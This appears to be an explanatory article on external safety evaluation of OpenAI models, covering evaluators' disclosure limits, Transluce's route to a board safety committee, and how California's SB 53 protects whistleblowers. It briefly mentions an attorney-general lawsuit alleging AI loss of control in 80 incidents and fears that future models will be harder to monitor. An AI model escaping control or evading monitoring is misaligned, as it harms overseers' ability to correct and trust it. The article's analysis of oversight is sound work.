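*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This should keep rumours and misunderstandings out of Apollo's reports. However, OpenAI could refuse to confirm something true but embarrassing, in which case Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

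Transluce, another assessor, negotiated a way to bypass OpenAI's managers. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The committee could hear employees' disputes about sharing in the same way. It would be a better judge than the managers who made the disputed decisions, although it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

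### What whistleblower law protects

Companies can break or rewrite their own policies, so employees also need legal protection. General US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

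The law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing these employees for certain disclosures, or from using contracts or policies to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's rules on advanced AI. The protected recipients are:

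- California's attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

A non-profit evaluator isn't on this list, even if the company has invited it in. SB 53 therefore probably wouldn't protect an employee who gave METR confidential information without permission, and a safe harbor for outside researchers wouldn't either.

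SB 53 might protect some of the concerns the three researchers raised inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, and Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. But the law generally defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A fear that future models will be harder to monitor might be too general to meet that definition.

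If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule would help someone who suspects a pretext, but only if she had made a protected disclosure. OpenAI's stated reason, the mishandling of sensitive information, is the kind of independent reason a company would try to prove.

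In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SB 53 would protect an OpenAI safety researcher who took him evidence of a qualifying danger. To protect a researcher who took the same evidence to METR, California would have to add approved evaluators to the law's list of recipients, and it could require them to meet security standards first.
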